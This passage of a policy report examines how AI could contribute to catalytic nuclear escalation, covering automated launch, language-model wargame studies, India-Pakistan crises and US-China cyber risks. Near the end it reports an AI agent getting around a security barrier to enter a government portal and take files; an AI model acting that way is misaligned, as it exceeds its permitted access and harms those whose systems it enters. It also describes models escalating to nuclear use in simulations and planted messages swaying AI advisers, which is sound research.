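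An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the quality of checking matters. Suppose leaders who can consult separate evidence reject nine false warnings in ten, while leaders who see only the software's conclusion reject one in ten. If separate evidence is available for 80 per cent of false warnings, leaders will believe 26 per cent of them. If it is available for only 20 per cent, they will believe 74 per cent. A person makes every decision in both scenarios, so both would equally satisfy a rule requiring human control.

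People sometimes trust a machine too much, as the Patriot crews and the pilots in the flight-simulator experiments did, and sometimes rightly doubt it, as Petrov did. A president would probably have much less practice than these operators at judging a system's output. Nobody has observed a head of state deciding on nuclear use with an AI adviser, so the claim that automation bias would carry over to that decision is untested.

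This argument has some force in a catalytic crisis. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fake recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to distort warning indicators and even internal military communications. An instigator who could do this would benefit whenever a reader trusted a system's summary without asking for its sources.

### Accurate information and bad choices

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) mainly argue that better information would not necessarily lead to better decisions. They argue that ordinary human weaknesses, amplified by the speed and volume of AI-generated information, could be enough to cause a nuclear war. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin wrote the 2012 article from which Johnson took the idea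 of a double-sided attack.

One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Another is focusing on an immediate goal, such as stopping an attack, and losing sight of consequences that are harder to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a ground war against Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

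In the first group, 31.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 people, and in the second, 27.6 per cent supported one that would kill 20 times as many. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but 40 per cent chose one of the two, mostly the smaller. Seeing the larger strike seems to have made the smaller one look more acceptable.

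Even when a human makes the launch decision, a person or software has to draw up the list of options. A system could give a leader accurate casualty estimates and still make nuclear use more likely by listing a very destructive strike beside a less destructive one, and no rule about who decides would prevent that.

However, the experiment is weaker evidence about how people would choose in a war between nuclear-armed rivals. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so participants didn't have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation against their own cities. They were also members of the public answering a survey, without advisers or responsibility for the result. The experiment tested how people choose among nuclear options. Slovic and Lin argue that AI would make such choices worse, but the experiment didn't test that claim because it involved neither AI nor deception.

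Their essay also suggests that an instigator could use a simpler method than the faked launcher movements in Johnson's second scenario. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for attack. If officials are ready to misread a real movement, the instigator might need to forge only the explanation, for instance by waiting for a routine exercise and leaking a false order that makes it look like preparation for war.

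### Why a state might automate nuclear threats

So far this section has assumed that governments will keep their promises. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain why one might not. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. A machine that launches automatically when the other side crosses a line may make the threat more convincing, because no leader can back out.

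Singer notes that leaders dislike giving up control, but a leader who automates a threat gives it up on purpose. The Soviet Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, is a partial precedent. It monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack, and if it could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. That system was for retaliation and kept a person in the process. Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned about a state that uses automation to take territory.

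An experiment tested how more than 1,000 members of the British public and over 100 Members of Parliament would respond to an automated nuclear threat. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and was threatening to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. They were randomly assigned to read either that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention or that people controlled the launch. Among the public, the share who believed Russia would carry out its threat was more than 13 percentage points higher when the launch was automated. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when facing the automated threat, although on average they didn't find it more believable.

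The result for the public is more reliable than the one for politicians. With about 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be around 3 points. With about 50 politicians in each group, it could be as high as 10 points, so a simple comparison would often show a nine-point gap by chance. The experiment also told participants that the automated system existed. A real government might be bluffing, and it would have to convince its enemy that the system existed without revealing the code. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, but that a state would be more tempted if it feared losing its leadership in a first strike or was losing a conventional war.

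Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers, working for a state or on their own, could exploit an automated system to try to start a nuclear war between their enemies. If the response were automated in the Estonian scenario, an instigator would have to make Russian sensors report a NATO intervention that was not happening. The third, fourth and fifth links would effectively disappear, because nobody would have to believe the report, decide to use force or choose to escalate.

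With the made-up probabilities used earlier for the five links, one attempt in 1,000 leads to nuclear war when people make the decisions. If an automated system launched whenever its sensors were fooled, and an instigator could fool them only once in 100 attempts, the risk per attempt would still be ten times higher. So human control removes part of the danger, even if leaders can still be deceived, and the case for keeping it doesn't depend on people being especially good at spotting fakes.

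Schwartz and Horowitz propose an international ban on automated launch, written into each country's own law. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible, but think a public commitment would give countries more to lose by cheating. They also recommend that nuclear-armed states protect their second-strike forces, so that they are less tempted to automate launch. Both measures would make it more likely that an instigator would have to deceive a president rather than an automated system, though neither would prevent that deception.

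### What simulated crises with language models show

Researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each led a different nation. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations could exchange messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

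They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2^x − 4, so de-escalation scored −2, violent non-nuclear escalation scored 28 and nuclear escalation scored 60. All five models escalated early on, and none showed a significant overall decline in its scores. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 sometimes used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time.

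These models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful as history and as an example of how a low percentage can mislead. In the neutral situation, nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but they averaged 1.2 per simulation because the eight nations took hundreds of actions over 14 days.

The same distinction matters for the 95 per cent figure from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, to which Singer was responding. The figure is the share of simulated crises that turned nuclear, not the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike when asked for advice once. Each crisis gave the models many turns in which to escalate. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions, independently each time, a crisis with 40 decisions would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one nuclear strike. In Payne's crises, models led opposing states, so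 one side's choices could also provoke the other. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark reports that threats in Payne's simulations were more likely to draw escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote a benchmark of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They gave every version of each scenario to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 responses, each a single recommendation. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats,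 and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of responses.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Inconsistent advice would be risky in a crisis, although users who noticed the inconsistency might trust the model less. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since states have different nuclear policies.

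One part of the benchmark comes close to testing how a model reacts to alarming information. The researchers added sentences that described the situation as a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a large nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by about 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models and had no significant effect on the others. An instigator who planted a similar message might therefore influence some AI advisers, but probably only slightly. The test doesn't show whether a model would recognise a false message, because the added sentences were true in the scenario.

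All three studies test models as decision-makers, or as advisers recommending a decision, and none assigns anyone the role of instigator. Rivera's simulations had enough nations and allowed private messages, so one nation could have set two others against each other, but the researchers didn't give any nation that aim. Payne's accidents can make an unintended act look deliberate, but they happen by chance rather than through a third party. The benchmark's scenarios involve only one or two states, and its fixed answers don't include asking for more information or contacting the rival privately. Those are probably the two most useful responses an adviser could recommend to a suspected forgery.

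## China, India and Pakistan

The history of India and Pakistan can show what governments do after a real attack, which simulated crises can't. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Since then, attacks by armed groups have brought them close to war several times, and in 2019 and 2025 each used air power against the other. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes South Asia as one of the most likely places for a nuclear war. China, which also has nuclear weapons, is India's rival and Pakistan's main arms supplier, so a dispute between any two of the three matters to the third.

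### Short distances, disputed borders and armed groups

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov 2020), the South Asian volume of a SIPRI series, collects essays by eight specialists from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Russia and the Netherlands. One of them, the Sri Lankan researcher Malinda Meegoda, explains how the region differs from the Cold War. American and Soviet missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, whereas ballistic missiles in South Asia would take less than ten minutes. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and their armies face each other across the Line of Control that divides it. Armed groups also fight there, and India accuses Pakistan of supporting them. Neither superpower ever suffered a terrorist attack at home that it blamed on the other, so the Cold War offers little guidance on how a nuclear-armed state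 would respond to such an attack.

Short flight times matter only once leaders fear that missiles are coming, and even then Pakistan has some protection against a hasty launch. According to Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani contributor to the volume, commanders hold the missiles but a separate body controls the warheads. Pakistan would have to bring the two together before it could launch in response to a false warning. It would lose this safeguard at sea, where it could not store missiles and warheads separately. On land, it would probably give up the safeguard late in a crisis, when a false warning would be most dangerous.

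### A rivalry with three sides

India and China fought a war in 1962 and still dispute their border. More than 20 soldiers died in clashes there in 2020, although neither side used firearms. India therefore adopts military AI with China in mind as well as Pakistan. In January 2019 General Bipin Rawat, then head of the Indian army, said that the "adversary on the northern border" was spending heavily on AI and cyberwarfare and that India could not be left behind, according to The Diplomat's *South Asia’s Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* (2023).

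Pakistan has to judge India's weapons by what they could do to Pakistan. Sial lists India's purchase of Russian S-400 air-defence systems, its own missile-defence programmes and its test of an anti-satellite weapon in March 2019. She sees these, together with more precise missiles, as signs that India is preparing to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces before Pakistan can use them. She expects Pakistan to respond with stronger defences or more mobile launchers, and fears that both countries may keep their forces on higher alert. Some Indian authors object to the label "South Asia" in discussions of nuclear risk because it leaves out China, which worries India most.

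India and Pakistan could both be sincere, partly because Pakistan has less than a tenth of China's area. A fleet of satellites and drones far too small to find China's mobile launchers might be able to search most of Pakistan. If India bought such a fleet as a modest first step against China, Pakistan would still have good reason to fear for its second-strike capability. Like RAND's Alarmists, Sial adds that such fears need not match what the rival has actually built.

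The three-way rivalry also blocks agreements. Topychkanov reports that Pakistan would like to negotiate nuclear arms control with India, that India cares more about China's arsenal, and that China shows no interest in exchanging data with India. Meegoda proposes a process that includes all three countries, with centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks and an agreement on incidents at sea. He concedes that even good measures could collapse at any moment without progress on the border disputes.

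The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan tied their rivalry more closely to the one between India and China. Pakistan used Chinese fighters, air-to-air missiles and air defences, and Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reported that China had become more prominent in India's military calculations about Pakistan. If India now prepares to defeat Pakistan's Chinese weapons, China may reasonably think those preparations would also help India in a war against China.

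A third rival could hinder or help an instigator. After an unexplained cyberattack, India would have two obvious suspects and might take longer to retaliate. But forged evidence that India was moving its missiles could alarm Pakistan and China at the same time.

### What scholars in the region expect

Topychkanov's contributors did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or between India and China, in the foreseeable future. At the time, India and Pakistan had few military uses for AI. Kritika Roy, an Indian contributor, thought India's slow and risk-averse procurement would keep AI out of its most critical systems for many years, and that its use in those systems would probably require another revolution in the technology.

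Such a revolution has arguably happened since. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026) describes automated air-defence networks in India and a Pakistani air force exercise in February 2026 that combined crewed aircraft with strike drones. Khan worries that if the victim of a drone strike blamed the wrong party, automated air defences could escalate the fighting further than anyone intended.

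Armed machines on disputed borders are another concern. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian admiral who contributed to the SIPRI volume, suggests using robotic sentinels to reduce the risk to soldiers. Topychkanov warns that such systems might raise false alarms that nobody has time to check, and that a neighbour might interpret their deployment as preparation for an attack. Either would be accidental or inadvertent escalation, since neither needs an instigator.

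Meegoda describes something closer to catalytic escalation. He thinks a non-state group could realistically obtain a cyberweapon like Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and use it against a civilian or military facility. The victim might blame a rival state, and the dispute could grow into a nuclear crisis. This would be difficult because Stuxnet's makers designed it for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and a group with a copy would have to rework it for any other target. The volume's conclusion also leaves open who would want to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. Some participants in the workshop behind the volume doubted that terrorists would use AI to do so.

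Later commentary makes bolder claims with little more evidence. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) warns that a single well-timed fake, such as a cloned voice ordering nuclear preparations, could push India or Pakistan into irreversible escalation. Naeem's *The Humanitarian Consequences of Strategic Miscalculation!* (2026) also argues that deepfakes and false reports could undermine deterrence.

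Indian and Pakistani writers each fear the other country's proxies. *Beyond Conventional War*, an essay by the retired Indian general Hasnain, discusses how cheap drones could change proxy warfare after a Turkish company agreed in September 2026 to supply Pakistan with 100,000 of them. *The New Battlefield* (Tareen 2026) presents AI as a new element in India's proxy war against Pakistan. As cheap drones become common, finding one after an attack will reveal less about who launched it, but each government will already suspect the other.

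### The Pulwama bombing, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Jaish-e-Muhammad, a group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack the same day. India immediately blamed Pakistan and withdrew its trade privileges the next day. On 26 February, the second day of the SIPRI workshop in Colombo, Indian aircraft struck what India described as a militant camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan. The following day, Pakistani aircraft bombed the Indian side of the Line of Control, and Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. Indian air defences also shot down one of India's own helicopters by mistake.

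AI had no known part in the Pulwama bombing or the air strikes that followed, but Sial cites the crisis as evidence that manipulated information can lead to escalation, as does Johnson in passing. False images spread widely, but many were old photographs or video-game footage with new captions, which did not require AI. They may not have changed India's response, since India had also used force after an attack on soldiers at Uri in 2016. The deaths at Pulwama, the group's claim of responsibility and an approaching election gave India's leaders enough reason to act.

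Pakistan helped end the crisis by returning the pilot on 1 March, while the United States and other governments pressed both sides to stop. Critics later accused India's air force of exaggerating the damage at Balakot. The exaggeration may have helped calm the crisis, because India's government could claim revenge and Pakistan had few losses to retaliate for.

India and Pakistan may have come closer to nuclear use than they appeared to at the time. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that an Indian counterpart told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. Pakistan's army chief denied it and thought India was preparing its own. According to Pompeo, American officials needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. If he remembers correctly, both governments held the kind of false belief an instigator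 would want to create, though nobody is known to have planted it, and both waited long enough for American officials to correct it.

### The accidental missile launch, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air defences detected it at 6:43 pm and it crashed at 6:50 pm, according to the Pakistani military timeline in The Express Tribune's *India's 'errant' missile and Aman Ki Asha*. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody.

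India at first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Its inquiry later found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and Kadidal (2022) reported that they were dismissed that August. The air force said in a 2024 court filing that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. This was a human error and AI had no known role, although the launch vehicle is called a "Mobile Autonomous Launcher". Nobody could stop the missile after launch because it apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*.

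Pakistan could tell almost at once that the missile had come from India, but not why it had been launched. Its military spokesman said that the missile was certainly unarmed and left India to explain the launch, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. India took two days to admit the accident. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own, and some Pakistanis still doubt that the launch was an accident. Atia Ali Kazmi, for example, argues that it was most likely deliberate.

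Of the three events, this one most resembles the hijacked drone in the earlier example. A real weapon crossed the border and Pakistan correctly identified its owner, so only the intention was in doubt. Pakistan waited for an explanation, which is evidence that such incidents don't always lead straight to retaliation. But waiting was easier because this was a single unarmed missile in peacetime. A lawyer for the Indian government later told a court that the accident could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*, but he was opposing a dismissed officer's case and so had reason to stress the danger.

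Pakistan had only seven minutes between detection and impact, too little time to get a reliable answer from India. The two countries have agreements on giving notice of missile tests and on reducing the risk of nuclear accidents, but neither agreement covers a conventional missile fired by mistake. In May 2025 India fired armed BrahMos missiles at Pakistan. If one had gone astray that week, Pakistan would almost certainly have taken it for part of the attack.

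### The four-day conflict, 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam. The next day, India suspended its river-sharing treaty with Pakistan. Pakistan denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation, according to Spheres of Influence. India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the group it blamed, but most outside governments accepted its conclusion because Pakistan had a long record of supporting militants. India struck nine sites on 7 May, starting four days of fighting. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the fighting as the worst direct military violence between the two countries since the 1999 Kargil war.

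India and Pakistan both used drones to cause damage for the first time in their rivalry. On the night of 7 May, Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones over northern and western India, but its military spokesmen denied it. The next morning, India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with drones and described this as a reply of the same kind and intensity. To Pakistanis who had heard the denial, India's attack looked like fresh aggression, so the denial increased the pressure on Pakistan's military to attack again. The Stimson Center paper reports that some members of Pakistan's elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before.

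India's weapons reportedly included the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks radar signals without a person choosing each target. The Stimson Center paper does not attribute any escalation to a mistake by such a weapon. Many of Pakistan's drones were simple models that may have served to clutter Indian radars. Khan proposes a hotline for drone incidents, which could clear up genuine mistakes, although a call that night might only have produced the same denial.

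AI was more visible in the propaganda. The Jerusalem Post reported that a deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat reached millions of people before anyone debunked it. The article treats the video as a Pakistani use of AI, although Indian nationalists had more to gain from it. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) describes another AI-generated video, of Pakistan's military spokesman. It also describes an Indian news outlet that urged people to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". Like the fake nuclear alert that Nazir and Imtiaz describe, these videos show that fakes can reach a huge audience during a conflict between nuclear-armed states. None of these sources shows that a commander acted on a fake.

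A false claim by an official may have been more dangerous. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman alleged that India had fired six missiles into its own state of Punjab. There is no evidence that this happened. The Stimson Center paper suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs that India was about to strike. In the second case, Pakistan would have wrongly expected an attack on the most intense night of the conflict.

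On 9 May, American officials were alarmed by intelligence whose content remains unknown. Vice President JD Vance, who had called the conflict "none of our business" the day before, telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. That night India struck at least 11 sites. One was the Nur Khan air base, which shares a military compound with the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners but is more than a kilometre from their offices. RUSI's *What can be learned from the latest conflict between India and Pakistan?* (2025) suggests that strikes this close to nuclear command may have helped convince major powers that the conflict had gone too far.

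On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the council that oversees nuclear weapons. Within about three hours Khawaja Asif, the defence minister who had believed the false Israeli threat in 2016, said there was no such meeting. Meanwhile, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told India that Pakistan was willing to stop. Pakistan's director of military operations tried to telephone his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. and got no answer. The two spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed a ceasefire at 3:30. By then Pakistan could claim it had hit back, and India apparently judged that further strikes were not worth the danger.

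### Armed groups and hidden instigators

In both 2019 and 2025, an attack by a few people led India and Pakistan to strike each other within about two weeks. These events support Johnson's view that a non-state group can set off a clash between nuclear-armed states. The fighting was also larger in 2025 than in 2019, and the Stimson Center paper predicts that future crises will be more severe. If one became nuclear, Pakistan would be more likely than India to use nuclear weapons first. Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* notes that India has declared it will not use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan's nuclear posture is meant to deter threats at every level of conflict.

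The sceptics can answer that both crises ended far short of nuclear use. Fewer than 200 people died in 2025, and both governments tried to limit each step. According to Dawn, both now believe that they can escalate a conventional conflict without crossing the nuclear threshold. That belief may be correct, but it could also make them more willing to fight. As with pre-emptive wars, there have been too few cases to tell. India and Pakistan have had about six serious crises since 1998, and even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would have been a 53 per cent chance that all six ended without it.

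Neither crisis is known to have involved a hidden instigator. Jaish-e-Muhammad acted openly in 2019, and India blamed Pakistan as its suspected sponsor. That accusation could be right, or partly right if Pakistan supported the group without ordering the attack. The third link requires a state to blame the wrong country before using force, and India may not have done so. It is also unclear whether either group of attackers wanted India and Pakistan to go to war. If they did not, the crises look more like small conflicts that draw in larger powers than catalytic escalation in the narrower sense.

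A hidden instigator could still exploit India's readiness to suspect Pakistan by staging an attack in Kashmir, and would need to forge very little evidence. India waited 12 days after the 2019 attack and 15 days after the 2025 attack before striking, and a similar delay would give investigators time to find signs of a false flag. But India took other action against Pakistan within a day of each attack, and more time helps little if a government has already decided who is responsible. A joint investigation, which Pakistan proposed in both 2022 and 2025, might reveal that someone had framed an innocent state. But a guilty state could make the same offer to gain time, so India has some reason to distrust such proposals.

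## The United States, China, North Korea and their neighbours

China, a background power in the rivalry between India and Pakistan, is one of the main rivals in East Asia. An instigator there would have more states to choose from, because the United States, China, Russia and North Korea all have nuclear weapons and military forces in the region. Treaties commit the United States to defend Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons, so a fight between two countries could quickly draw in others. The next section covers a RAND wargame about military AI set in this region.

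### Who might provoke whom

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. China claims the island, and the United States arms it without promising to fight for it. Russia might gain from such a war if American forces left Europe, and North Korea might gain if they left South Korea. If China blockaded Taiwan and American help seemed doubtful, Taiwan's own leaders would be in the position of Kahn's desperate country. To provoke a war, Russia or North Korea would have to mislead Washington, Beijing or both, but Taiwan might act openly. These are guesses about motive, and no public evidence shows that any of the three governments has considered provoking such a war.

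North Korea's government is probably the easiest to mislead. It has few satellites or other means of checking a warning, and it fears a sudden strike on its leaders, which South Korea openly prepares to carry out in a war. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Outsiders don't know whether "automatic" refers to a machine or to standing orders for officers. Either would help an instigator who could make an attack on the leadership seem real. SIPRI reports that other nuclear-armed states have also begun to include the threat from neighbours without nuclear weapons in their nuclear doctrines.

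It is harder to say who would want to deceive North Korea. China does not want a war on its border, Russia has used North Korean troops against Ukraine, and South Korea and Japan would be North Korea's first targets. That leaves non-state groups, which would struggle to plant false information in a country so cut off from the internet.

South Korea has waited for evidence after an attack. In March 2010 an explosion sank its warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. Investigators from several countries took about two months to conclude that a North Korean torpedo was responsible, and South Korea then cut trade instead of using force.

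Russia could instigate catalytic escalation or be drawn into it. Russian intelligence has already forged evidence against North Korea, when it left false traces at the 2018 Winter Olympics. But in 2024 the two countries signed a treaty that commits each to help the other if it is attacked, so framing North Korea could now draw Russia into the resulting war. China has had a similar treaty with North Korea since 1961. Russia and China have no such pact with each other, but they increasingly work together, so American officials might read a Russian cyberattack during a Taiwan crisis as part of a Chinese plan.

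### Weapons and networks that serve two purposes

Many of the region's military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that strategists call entanglement. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might protect its ships from conventional missiles by breaking into the network that sends orders to a DF-26 unit. China's commanders might conclude that the United States was trying to stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

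An instigator could cause the same misunderstanding by damaging the network while both sides expected war. China's commanders would then be wrong about who damaged it and for what purpose. The instigator would not have to forge anything to mislead them about the purpose, because the damage really would weaken their control of nuclear weapons. A third party could cause the same confusion by disrupting American early-warning satellites, which also have both uses.

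The instigator might not need to know which networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If one military network in ten did, an intruder who disrupted ten networks at random would have a 65 per cent chance of hitting at least one shared network (1 − 0.9^10). Disrupting 20 would raise the chance to 88 per cent. These chances would be lower if states guarded the shared networks better than the rest.

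SIPRI's 2019 East Asian volume, edited by Lora Saalman, collects the views of 13 experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States, and grew out of a September 2018 workshop in Beijing. It reports that China and North Korea increasingly leave others unsure whether some of their weapons, such as China's DF-ZF hypersonic glide vehicle, carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The experts expected uncrewed aircraft and submarines to become attractive carriers of nuclear weapons because they can stay out for a long time. If another vessel hit one, its owner might not be able to tell whether the collision was deliberate.

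According to Saalman, many of the experts saw AI as an equaliser that weaker states could use to strengthen their forces. It appeals especially to countries that have poor early warning and fear a disarming first strike, but these countries would also find it hardest to check the software's output. Saalman also describes how American weapons meant for Russia can alarm China. The United States has changed its nuclear posture partly because of its beliefs about Russia, while China worries about an American strike on its command system. The volume's summary and introduction explain how states misread each other, but do not discuss a third party deliberately causing them to do so.

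The same is true of the summary and introduction of CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which covers the United States, China and Russia. Jacob Stokes and his co-authors treat entanglement as one of three ways AI affects nuclear risk, alongside its use in nuclear command and its effect on the balance of forces. They argue that the danger of any particular use depends on what people still do, whether AI favours attack or defence, and whether everything else fails if the AI system does.

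Single points of failure matter greatly for catalytic escalation. If one program combines data from several sensors for both conventional and nuclear commanders, an instigator may need to fool only that program, not each sensor. CNAS recommends AI-enabled defences for computer networks and satellites, partly so that rivals have less reason to attack them. Stronger defences should also make a third party's attack less likely to succeed.

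Chinese strategists share some of these concerns. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, writes that they still see the entanglement of new technologies across domains as a source of national and international risk. In November 2025 China published an arms control white paper that, for the first time, included a chapter on governing outer space, cyberspace and AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China had already warned in an official 2021 paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

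### A break-in discovered during a crisis

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) uses leaders' statements, American policy documents and Chinese military writing to examine how China or the United States would react to finding an intruder in an important network during a crisis. A serious cyberattack usually takes months or years of preparation inside the target's network. That preparation looks almost the same as spying, and an intruder who came to spy can later use the same access to attack. The victim therefore can't tell what the intruder wants, and the intruder can't credibly promise not to attack.

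Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways a government might react to a break-in on its computer networks. It might use force because it fears that an attack is about to disable its weapons, or use force mainly for other reasons, with the break-in as one more argument. It might dismiss the break-in as bluster, or it might take the threat seriously and still hold back. Time pressure, anger and a shortage of technical experts among those deciding make the first reaction more likely. Staff who defend networks may see a break-in as routine, while a general who rarely deals with them may see it as the start of a war.

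Buchanan and Cunningham found that American officials understood this danger but had become more relaxed about it. In 2012 President Obama required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 the Trump administration gave commanders more freedom. Chinese military texts noted that spying and preparing to attack look alike, but did not discuss how this could make a crisis worse. One influential book from 2013 described cyber reconnaissance as unlikely to start a war. They thought that China had probably overlooked the risk, though they accepted that it might have considered it and found it small.

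The study is mostly about two states misreading each other, but third parties appear in it several times. Chinese military writers worried that North Korean cyberattacks could draw China into a conflict. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, generally doubted that cyberattacks would cause escalation. But he said a third party's intrusion could become "a fuse for an unintended crisis" if a state discovered it during a military operation or if the intruder hid well. His example was Solar Sunrise, the 1998 break-in that American officials briefly linked to Iraq. Liu's concern is broader than catalytic escalation because the third party need not want a war, but one that did could exploit the same circumstances.

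An instigator's break-in would also be easy to mistake for a rival's because rivals' break-ins are common. In a crisis, China would search its networks more thoroughly and might find American intruders who had been there for years. The United States could truthfully deny only the instigator's break-in, and China would have little reason to believe the denial. The instigator might not need to forge traces either. A Chinese military text that Buchanan and Cunningham cite recommends false flags to disguise an attacker's identity, so an American official who knew this might suspect China even if the evidence correctly pointed to North Korea.

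Other findings support the sceptics. Buchanan and Cunningham note that a government with several enemies may be wary of blaming the wrong one, and the United States has at least three enemies with capable hackers. Some Chinese experts objected that the case for cyber escalation is based on logic instead of evidence, since states rarely respond to cyberattacks with military force. Buchanan and Cunningham called their findings tentative because the United States and China had not faced a military crisis since both acquired cyber capabilities. Their evidence makes the third link more plausible, but the fourth is still supported only by argument.

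The study appeared in 2020 and does not examine how AI agents might change the problem. A recent incident suggests one way. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got around a security barrier and entered a government portal, where it took internal files. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV described the case in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). If such an agent entered a Chinese military network during a Taiwan crisis, investigators could correctly trace it to an American company but wrongly conclude that Washington had sent it. The intrusion would be an accident unless someone had deliberately steered the agent there.

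Chinese hackers may be preparing attacks inside the United States as well. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, considers that possibility and urges the air force to train in advance with the civilians who defend American networks.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Buchanan and Cunningham recommended official talks on military cyber operations and a dedicated line for cyber crises. They suggested that scholars start with break-ins by third parties, because China would find that easier to discuss than its own operations. The 2026 talks have been about AI more generally, and trade officials have led much of the work.

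In May, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported by Qin (2026). At that month's summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its account of the summit, China said that AI must stay under human control, which extends the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi beyond nuclear weapons. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, point out that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

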